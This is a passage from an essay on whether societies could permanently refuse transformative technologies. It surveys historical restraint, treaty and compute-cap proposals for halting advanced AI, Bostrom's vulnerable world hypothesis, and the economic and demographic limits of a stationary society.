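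The most recent refusal is of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that viruses and other natural enemies might be unable to attack it. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

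The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so they made their call before any company or army had a stake in the result. The call has no legal force. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict. This is hard to decide because individual mirror molecules could make good drugs (the body breaks them down slowly), but the techniques for making them would also help someone build a whole cell. Critics of a broad ban, such as the Chinese biochemist Ting Zhu, don't want it to stop useful research along with the dangerous kind. This is about as easy as selective relinquishment gets, since a mirror bacterium would offer little benefit and would threaten its makers along with everyone else.

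### The wider sample

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected many more cases. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that states and companies have often delayed or abandoned technologies that people at the time considered inevitable. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that scatter radioactive dust, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered. Maas has described a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, but he says many still need proper analysis.

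Maas suspects that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that armies built and forget the ones that were never built. This is a fair point, but a list compiled by looking for restraint can also exaggerate it. Without a matching list of technologies that people considered and then built, we can't tell whether 160 cases are a large share of the total or a tiny one. Some of the cases are also doubtful. Maas includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts. He also includes the decline of electric cars after 1900, which he attributes to the masculine image of petrol engines, though the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation.

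AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. This excludes inventions that were merely too expensive or did not work. The project finds its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing, so it cannot say how common such cases are either. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

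| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 |

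If these estimates are even roughly right, societies can pass up enormous benefits for decades without a dictator forcing them to. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes this mostly to social norms, especially those backed by regulation. Regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse. The group's main doubt is whether those who held back had much incentive to proceed. Most of the gain from an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, and a company that expects to keep little of the benefit has little reason to pursue it.

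One of the group's findings shows how a refusal can partly sustain itself. Technologies normally get cheaper as people build more of them. After about 1970, public opposition and regulation cut the number of new nuclear plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The high cost then became another reason not to build. This kind of mechanism could make the hazard rate fall over time. But it depends on nobody else learning to build the technology cheaply, and norms are mostly local, as when France kept building reactors after Italy banned them.

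Norms can also break down quickly. For decades climate scientists treated geoengineering as a subject that respectable researchers avoided. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. Governments can instead break a norm in secret, and AI Impacts gives the Soviet weapons programme as its best example.

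Both Maas and AI Impacts are cautious about applying this to AI. Maas notes that restraint came more easily when a technology took long, uncertain effort with no profit along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, and many of them compete, as do the states backing them. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas nobody can disguise a half-built nuclear plant for long.

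### From decades to millennia

Societies have fairly often refused a useful technology for decades, at least where the benefits were spread thinly or a substitute existed, but they have rarely done so for a century or two. The Amish have managed about one century inside a society that adopted what they refused, and Japan managed a little over two before it became impossible to continue. None of these cases was a worldwide, long-lasting refusal of a technology that a great many people badly wanted.

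Japan's two centuries of refusal are far too little evidence to predict whether a society could refuse a technology for 10,000 years. A refusal with a 10% chance of failing each century has a 77% chance of lasting 250 years, while one with a 0.1% chance of failing each century has a more than 99% chance. Knowing that a refusal lasted 250 years would therefore hardly help us tell which kind it was. Over 10,000 years, though, the stronger refusal would probably survive and the weaker one almost certainly would not.

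Even a large number of successful cases would not show that a refusal is likely to last 10,000 years. Suppose that all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine and independent of one another, and that each had lasted 50 years without failing. At 95% confidence, those 8,000 years of experience would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 4% per century, which would give a refusal about a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Showing that a refusal had an even chance of lasting 100,000 years would take some 430,000 years of experience without a failure, which is longer than our species has existed.

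The same lack of data means history can't prove that a very long refusal is impossible. Every refusal so far was local, recent or incomplete, and a society without those limits might have a much lower failure rate. But any argument that such a society could last would have to rest on how its institutions worked, because there is no precedent.

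## Could a worldwide refusal be enforced?

Somebody would have to enforce a worldwide refusal, because a country or company that broke it could gain a great deal. How hard it would be to enforce depends mainly on how strongly competition pushes people towards the technology and how much equipment they need to build it.

### How competition spreads a technology

Suppose two neighbouring states are equally strong, and one adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed. If the other doesn't copy it, it loses trade and influence, and eventually its rival may conquer it or dictate terms to it, as Perry did to Japan. The technology spreads either way, and after this has happened enough times, most of the surviving states are ones that adopted whatever worked. Similarly, firms that refuse a cheaper method lose customers to firms that use it. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall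 result, and many participants may dislike it.

Small groups keep much of their freedom under this pressure. The Amish can plough with horses partly because an army with modern technology defends them. The pressure falls on states and firms that have to compete, and it weakens when competition weakens, as may have happened in Tokugawa Japan. *Technological Change and the International System* tests this idea on a much larger scale, using records of how quickly countries have adopted twenty major technologies since 1820. It finds that countries adopted them faster when power was spread among rivals than when a few states held most of it.

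A single dominant power would face little of this pressure, because it could give up a technology without falling behind anyone. It could also forbid everyone else to develop the technology, but the refusal would then last only as long as that one government wanted it.

The pressure also fails when a technology frightens its owner as much as the owner's enemies. Biological weapons are partly like this, and many campaigners against advanced AI hope that governments will see it the same way. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) calls for governments to prevent both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Aguirre, a physicist and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, argues that AGI would absorb power from the people who built it instead of giving them more. A government that believed this would have no reason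 to race to build AGI.

But a refusal will hold only if the participants fear the technology more than they fear their rivals. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they might have tested it anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Restraint is even harder with AI, because each improvement is useful and nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins, so every competitor has a reason to go slightly further.

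In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre lists four ways an AI race can end:

- An agreement or an outside force stops it.
- One competitor wins and stops the others.
- The competitors destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Only the first looks compatible with a peaceful refusal, and no competitor can bring it about alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

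### Two designs for refusing advanced AI

Both Aguirre and Scher's group would enforce a refusal mainly by controlling computing hardware. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, but the most advanced AI chips are expensive and very few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their circuits.

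Both designs measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training a model takes an enormous number of them, and each run of the model takes additional operations. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures hardware speed.

In *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of the essay, Aguirre would prohibit superintelligence outright by capping computation. AGI is harder to define, so he identifies it by its combination of high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. The makers of a system with all three would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm it did even if they had been careful. Some executives could also face criminal charges. He expects this to deter companies from building such systems until they can make them safe.

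Companies could escape the strictest rules by building AI systems that lack autonomy, generality or high capability. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if it is not very capable, and a highly capable general system is acceptable if it mostly can't act on its own. This would let a society keep many of the benefits of AI. However, today's leading AI agents arguably have all three properties, so a strict regulator could conclude that companies are already selling systems with the forbidden combination.

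The treaty Scher's group drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, is much stricter. Its unit of hardware is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computation | 10²⁷ FLOP in total behind any output of a model | 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, 10²³ to train an existing one further |
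| Limit on hardware | Models may run at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the speed of 100,000 H100s | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Oversight begins at | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP |
| Other main controls | Liability, licences and safety standards | Limits on research into AI methods and chips |

Aguirre's cap on computation is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's. Some developers were already exceeding the treaty's limit in 2025, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the limit by mid-2025, but nobody could train them much further.

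The designs also rely on different kinds of inspection. Aguirre would build most of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could report its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. He thinks only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate. Scher's group do not trust such locks yet and would station American and Chinese inspectors on site. The inspectors would have to give written approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would check that developers used only permitted techniques.

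The United States and China would lead the treaty's council, and either could veto its decisions. Members would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. If the council suspected a secret project, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. A country could leave after twelve months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its AI hardware. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, even in a country that had never signed.

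Scher's group acknowledge that restricting research is the most controversial part of their treaty. The treaty would forbid work on more efficient training methods, on ways to split training among scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track their jobs and put auditors inside some organisations. This may be feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, but millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

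The treaty's focus on training has also dated quickly. Scher's group chose it because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a treaty signed today would probably have to monitor what people ask their AI systems to do, or take the most capable ones out of service.

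Neither design is a permanent refusal. Scher's group want a halt that might last decades and would end once researchers had a reliable record of solving safety problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building controllable AGI later. Tying the refusal to safety makes it easier to enforce at first, because governments that fear an uncontrollable machine have a reason to comply. If researchers showed that they could control it, that reason would disappear and the pressure to compete would return. A society that wanted to avoid transformative AI permanently would have to keep refusing a technology that everyone thought safe and enormously profitable.

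### Why a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²¹ in ten years, about a thousandth as much. A treaty that still allowed 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit models as capable as those that take about 10²⁷ today, which is Aguirre's much looser cap.

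The actual rate seems to be faster. Scher's group use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over ten years, it would fall by a factor of 59,049. The same 10²⁴ FLOP limit would then permit capabilities that take about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, nearly sixty times Aguirre's cap.

Scher's group calculates that 16 H100s running efficiently would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single H100 would take 32 years.

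| Years from now | Time one H100 needs if the requirement halves each year | Time it needs if the requirement falls threefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 years | 32 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 48 days |
| 10 | 11 days | 5 hours |

These figures ignore improvements in the chips themselves, which would shorten the times further.

Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller targets. Scher's group think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At the threefold rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 a little over four years from now.

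The treaty could keep blocking the same capabilities by lowering its thresholds, but it would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster it allows from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years. After ten years the threshold would be lower than the computing power of a present-day smartphone, and enforcing it would mean inspecting people's homes and the devices they carry. Scher's group doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main argument for restricting research.

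The threefold rate probably overstates the danger in one way. It comes from a period when researchers were using larger and larger computers, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that much of the gain came from methods that help most at large scale. Small models improved far more slowly. A cap that kept training runs small might therefore erode more slowly than the table suggests. But AI systems can now help find better methods, which could speed up the erosion if nobody stopped them.

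A ban on research would slow this progress, but a refusal meant to last for centuries would work only if it stopped almost completely. Even if the computation required fell by only 7% a year, it would fall more than a thousandfold in a century. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher's group cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own. A secret discovery of that size would give inspectors little warning. There is probably a lot left to discover, since people learn from far less data than AI models do.

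Aguirre accepts that computation caps will become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant. He values them as a way to gain time, and they look fairly good for that purpose. They can't be the permanent basis of a refusal unless knowledge about AI also stops improving.

### Policing a technology that anyone could build

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about what happens when something very dangerous becomes easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far through luck.

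Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this could close its physics departments, but students would guess why, and foreign scientists would find the secret independently. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. AI that requires a giant data centre resembles the real bomb, because inspectors can look for the equipment. If the amount of computing hardware needed keeps falling, a ban on AI will become harder to enforce, as in Bostrom's example.

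The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

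- States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He finds giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising" as a response, though he supports holding back particular technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. He also doubts that anyone could change human motives enough. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction given the chance. That would be over 8,000 people today, and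 halving the number would not help much.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom concludes that general protection against technologies that could devastate civilization would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. As an example of what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. Global governance would be needed to make every state take part, because a single state that exempted its citizens could become a base for the forbidden activity. In principle, one dominant superpower could impose the system on everyone else.

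Bostrom calculates that if such monitoring cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. For today's population, that is about $1.2 trillion a year. He chose the price to illustrate what might soon become affordable, not to estimate the current cost. He adds that the system might save money by reducing crime. The obstacles are mostly political. He concedes that a despot could use the same system to prevent rebellion, but does not say whether the protection would be worth that risk.

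His policing is meant to make continued technological development safe, but a society that refused transformative AI would need similar powers once people could build it at home. Its task might even be harder, because far more people would like a machine that could make them rich or cure their child's illness than want to destroy a city. The police would also need AI to interpret the recordings of eight billion people, and that AI might itself count as transformative.

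The urn model has limits, some of which Bostrom acknowledges. In its simplest form, nobody knows a ball's colour until it is drawn, which would make selective relinquishment impossible. In practice, people often have clues about a technology's dangers beforehand, as the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did. David Manheim raises a different problem in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that technology can also endanger civilization by making it so complex and interdependent that it becomes fragile. A catastrophe can then result from many inventions that looked harmless individually, rather than from a single black ball.

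If Manheim is right, the enforcement Bostrom describes would not prevent every danger, even if it worked perfectly. Police can catch someone building a forbidden machine, but nobody commits a crime when power grids, banks and supply chains come to depend on each other too much. Monitoring everyone through one worldwide system might make this worse, since many other institutions would come to rely on it. A society that refused transformative AI would still have to limit its own complexity, which inspecting computer chips would not help it do.

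### Policy in December 2026

No major government has capped the computation that people may use to train AI or banned research into more capable systems. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a computation limit, but it only requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks. In the United States, six companies have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The government has also acted more forcefully. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to a *Lawfare* analysis published in October, but they were back on 1 July. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models,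 but none has become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication *Transformer*. China said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. That same month an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which is more a way of competing with China than a step towards ending the competition. All of these measures are based on the assumption that companies will keep building stronger AI, and governments have not yet agreed even to a temporary worldwide moratorium, let alone a permanent refusal.

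## Could the economy and the population hold steady?

A world that permanently refused transformative technology could still fail by running out of materials or people. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell considered such failures in "Can a Scientific Society Be Stable?", a lecture he gave to the Royal Society of Medicine in London on 29 November 1949 and later made the last chapter of *The Impact of Science on Society* (1953). He asked whether a society that runs on scientific knowledge could last as ancient Egypt had, or whether it contains forces that must end in decay or explosion.

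### Russell's conditions

Russell sorted the possible causes of instability into physical, biological and psychological ones. The physical cause is that industry and farming use up irreplaceable soil, metals and fuel. Scientists find new sources, but he expected each to yield less for the same land and labour, and thought the world was "living on capital".

The biological cause is population growth. In 1949 the world was gaining about 58,000 people a day, and Russell thought this would lead to hunger and wars over food unless birth rates fell. A country that limited its births would not be safe, because a rival with a growing population would eventually become stronger and take its food. He concluded that only a world government could solve the problem humanely.

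The psychological cause is that people become enraged or listless when their surroundings change faster than their habits can, or when large organisations control most of their day. Some then welcome war as an escape. Refusing transformative technology would probably reduce the strain of rapid change, but enforcing the refusal would require more supervision.

Russell decided that a scientific society could be stable on four conditions:

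- One government rules the whole world and has a monopoly of armed force.
- Prosperity is so widespread that no part of the world has reason to envy another.
- The birth rate is low everywhere, so that the population is stationary or nearly so.
- People have room for initiative in work and play, and power is spread as widely as the political and economic framework allows.

Russell wanted a government strong enough to ration the world's food and raw materials, but such a government would find it hard to spread power widely. He hoped that federal government and semi-independent bodies, such as the English universities of his day, would help.

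Some of his facts and forecasts were wrong. He said Cornwall's tin was exhausted, but miners worked there until 1998 and stopped mainly because the price was low. He feared appalling misery within about fifty years if opponents of birth control succeeded. Birth rates fell instead, as he had thought possible if poor countries became prosperous. The population still more than tripled, and better crops and more fertiliser fed most of the extra people.

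That outcome supports Russell's most important claim, that scientific progress is a condition "even of maintaining the degree of prosperity already achieved". He argued that a society with a fixed technique would use up the raw materials that the technique requires "in no very long time". Farmers restricted to the methods of 1949 could hardly have fed eight billion people. If he is right, total relinquishment cannot last, because it rules out the inventions that would replace whatever runs out. Selective relinquishment could still work, since a society could ban advanced AI and keep improving its mines, farms and power stations.

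### An economy that does not grow

In economics, a stationary state is an economy whose population and physical capital (its machines, buildings and roads) stay roughly constant. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill wrote that as capital accumulated, profits would fall until people no longer found it worthwhile to invest more, though inventions and investment abroad could postpone this. Earlier economists had dreaded the stationary state, but Mill thought it might make life better. He expected invention to continue, and thought people could use new machines to shorten the working day instead of producing more.

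A stationary economy must keep replacing capital as it wears out. If its capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, people must spend 15% of each year's output on replacements. They can do this indefinitely, provided they can find the materials.

The American economist Herman Daly, who revived Mill's idea in the 1970s, proposed three rules for this in 1990:

- Use renewable resources, such as timber and fish, no faster than they grow back.
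- Produce waste no faster than the environment can absorb it.
- Use non-renewable resources, such as oil, no faster than renewable substitutes become available.

Under the rule about non-renewable resources, an oil producer might invest part of its profits in solar panels, so that by the time the wells run dry, the panels supply as much energy as the oil did. The rule works only if people already know of a substitute or are free to invent one, so Russell's point applies here too.

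Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had taught Daly, thought even a steady state was impossible in the long run. In *Energy and Economic Myths* (1975), he argued that any constant rate of use, however low, eventually exhausts a finite stock. A shrinking economy would exhaust it too, unless it shrank towards nothing. Daly accepted that no economy could last forever and defended the steady state as a way of lasting longer.

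Suppose a mineral would last 100 years at today's rate of use. Halving the rate would make it last 200 years, and cutting the rate by 1% every year would make it last forever, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … adds up to 100 years' worth. But after a century people would be using only 37% as much each year as today, and after a thousand years about 0.004%. To live as well as before, they would have to get about 1% more out of each tonne every year. That would itself be technological progress, and it could not continue for a thousand years, because no design can make a wire do the same job with 1/23,000 of the metal.

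Recycling slows the loss. If products last 30 years on average and people recover a fixed share of the metal each time, a society that has stopped mining would lose half of its metal on this schedule:

| Share recovered each time | Time until half the metal is gone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years |
| 95% | about 400 years |
| 99% | about 2,100 years |
| 99.9% | about 21,000 years |

Current recycling practice is near the top of the table. The United Nations Environment Programme found in 2011 that fewer than a third of the 60 metals it examined were recycled at rates above 50% after being discarded.

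However, the metal people lose still exists in dumps, soil and seawater, and with enough energy they could collect it again. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres made this reply to Georgescu-Roegen in 1999, and it is a good one. The Earth receives thousands of times more energy from the Sun than people use, and living things have recycled the same elements for more than three billion years. Georgescu-Roegen also doubted that solar equipment could ever supply the energy to reproduce itself, but modern panels generate as much energy as was used to make them within a few years and then run for decades.

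So the objection is much weaker than it was in 1975, at least over 100,000 years, but nobody has run an industrial economy on sunlight and recycled materials. The world still gets about four fifths of its energy from fossil fuels, and a society that stopped developing its technology today would run short of them long before 10,000 years had passed. Russell's claim was true of the technology of 1949 and is still true of the technology of 2026, but it may not be true of every possible technology. A society that first learned to live on renewable energy and nearly complete recycling might then be able to stop further development, so the date of a total relinquishment is very important.

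### The limit on steady growth

Defenders of growth think a stationary economy is unnecessary. *Infinite Growth* (2022), an essay replying to opponents of growth, argues that new knowledge will compensate for resource depletion. New knowledge has done so for about two centuries, but the economy cannot keep growing at a fixed percentage for very long.

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Energy would run out sooner. According to the blog Do the Math, if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output after 1,350 years.

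One reply is that value can grow without using more material, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky answers this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by imagining a year in which every second is worth as much to one person as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2% annual growth would reach their combined value after about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to be about 20 billion times better still. He does not claim to have proved this impossible, but it could hardly happen without completely re-engineering human experience, which a society that avoids transformative technology has ruled out.

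Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 0.1% a year, a rate too slow to notice, an economy would be about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times larger after 100,000 years. If it instead added a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of today's output, it would be only 165 times larger after 8,200 years.

Karnofsky concludes that growth will end in stagnation or collapse, or else speed up enormously and then hit its limits. He thinks the long record of accelerating growth makes an explosion more likely than a gradual slowdown, and that AI could drive such an explosion. A society that refuses transformative AI gives up that possibility, so it has to remain stable with a stagnant economy. But every society that lasts long enough will have a nearly stationary economy, whether or not it refuses transformative AI.

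### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The population now looks more likely to shrink than to grow too much, which was the more common worry until recently. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) works out how a shrinking population would affect the supply of ideas. In models of this kind, living standards rise because people discover things. A discovery made once can help everyone, unlike a loaf of bread, which feeds only whoever eats it. More people therefore make more discoveries and raise everyone's income.

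Jones writes the growth rate of knowledge as αN^λA^(−β), where A is the stock of knowledge and N is the population. Here β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If the population stays constant, people keep finding ideas and living standards rise without limit, though their growth rate falls over time when β is above zero. If the population shrinks at a constant percentage rate, knowledge and living standards level off while the number of people falls towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

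The two cases differ because a shrinking population will live only a finite number of person-years, and so will produce only a limited number of ideas. A population of eight billion that declines by 1% a year will live about 800 billion more person-years, however long the decline continues. Jones assumes productivity is growing by 1% a year when such a decline begins. Income per person then ends up only 60–90% higher than today if ideas get harder to find at the rate case studies suggest, and 170% higher if they don't get harder to find.

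Other economists are less worried. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a growth model in which productivity and output can outpace a falling population if research is productive enough. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds that the effect is likely to be negative but small, and to arrive only after a long adjustment. Weil's result is probably the better guide to the next few decades, but Jones's is more relevant to a future meant to last for millennia.

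In Jones's model, only people have ideas, so it is a better description of a society that refused transformative AI than of one that let AI systems do more and more of its research.

A society that had chosen a stationary state would not mind stagnant living standards, but it might lose the ability to replace what it uses up, which is a more serious problem. In the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), the economist Kevin Kuruc warns that using resources more efficiently depends on innovation and tax revenue, and that a shrinking population has less of both. But a smaller population also needs fewer resources. If the population fell by 1% a year, its use of a mineral could fall at the same rate with no improvement in technique, and the mineral would last as long as the population did.

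A very small population might even lose knowledge it already has. Jones mentions that technology in Tasmania seems to have declined over thousands of years of isolation, while the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. Archaeologists dispute how much the Tasmanians lost, but a few million people could hardly staff all the specialised trades that a modern hospital or chip factory depends on.

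### How far and how fast

A population in a rich country needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The world average has to be closer to 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put global fertility at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, and projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity has probably already fallen below replacement for the first time. They expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

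*The Demographic Dead End* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that American fertility is now below 1.6 children per woman. At 1.6, each generation is about three quarters the size of the last (1.6 ÷ 2.1 = 0.76). The table applies a rate of 1.6 and some other rates to a world of 8 billion people, assuming a replacement rate of 2.1 and 30-year generations. It leaves out the growth still to come from today's large number of young people.

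| Children per woman | After 10 generations (300 years) | After 30 generations (900 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 13 billion | 32 billion |
| 2.1 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 2.0 | 4.9 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1.6 | 530 million | about 2 million |
| 1.3 | 66 million | about 4,500 |

The table shows how little room for error a stationary population has, although nobody predicts that a single rate will last for 900 years. For the population to stay within a factor of ten of its starting size for 100,000 years, average fertility would have to stay within about 0.0015 of replacement. No society could do that by luck, so something would have to raise the birth rate when the population got too small and lower it when the population got too large.

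In the past, hunger and disease limited population growth, and farmers' large families made up the losses. Neither keeps the population steady in a rich country with contraception, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". Recoveries have been weak so far. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point in 40 of them, but 32 of those have since dropped back below 1.5.

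Government money has not achieved much either. Aris reports that Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) explains that such policies can raise annual fertility rates by changing when women have children, without much changing how many they have in their lifetimes. The paper finds no case of lifetime birth rates falling low and then rebounding.

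Even a successful recovery in fertility would not restore the population to its earlier size, because each generation at 1.6 children per woman shrinks it by another quarter. Over the long run, the population could keep falling until an ordinary disaster could end the society. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) warn that a small population is vulnerable to threats that a larger one would survive.

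### The groups that keep growing

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts several centuries of economic decline with a pause in innovation, starting in about 40 years, in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expects the population then to recover rather than die out, because insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, would keep growing until they dominated the world. Their resistance to innovation would put them at little disadvantage, because there would be hardly any innovation during that period.

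In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Hanson allows that achieving full artificial general intelligence or ending ageing before the population falls could avert the future he forecasts. Both would be transformative, so his forecast is especially relevant to a society that refuses transformative technology.

The Amish population has grown quickly, from about 178,000 in 2000 to 411,000 in 2025, according to estimates by the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. That is 3.4% a year, which doubles the population about every 21 years. At that rate, there would be 8 billion Amish in about 300 years. By then the rest of humanity, at 1.6 children per woman, would have shrunk to about half a billion.

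Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, explain why this need not happen. If nobody joins from outside, a group grows only if its fertility, divided by the replacement rate and multiplied by the share of its children who adopt its way of life, is more than 1. Amish families have about six children, which is 2.9 times replacement, and about 85% of the children stay, so the product is about 2.4, well above 1. But if they had 2.4 children each and the same share stayed, the product would be 0.97 and the Amish would slowly disappear.

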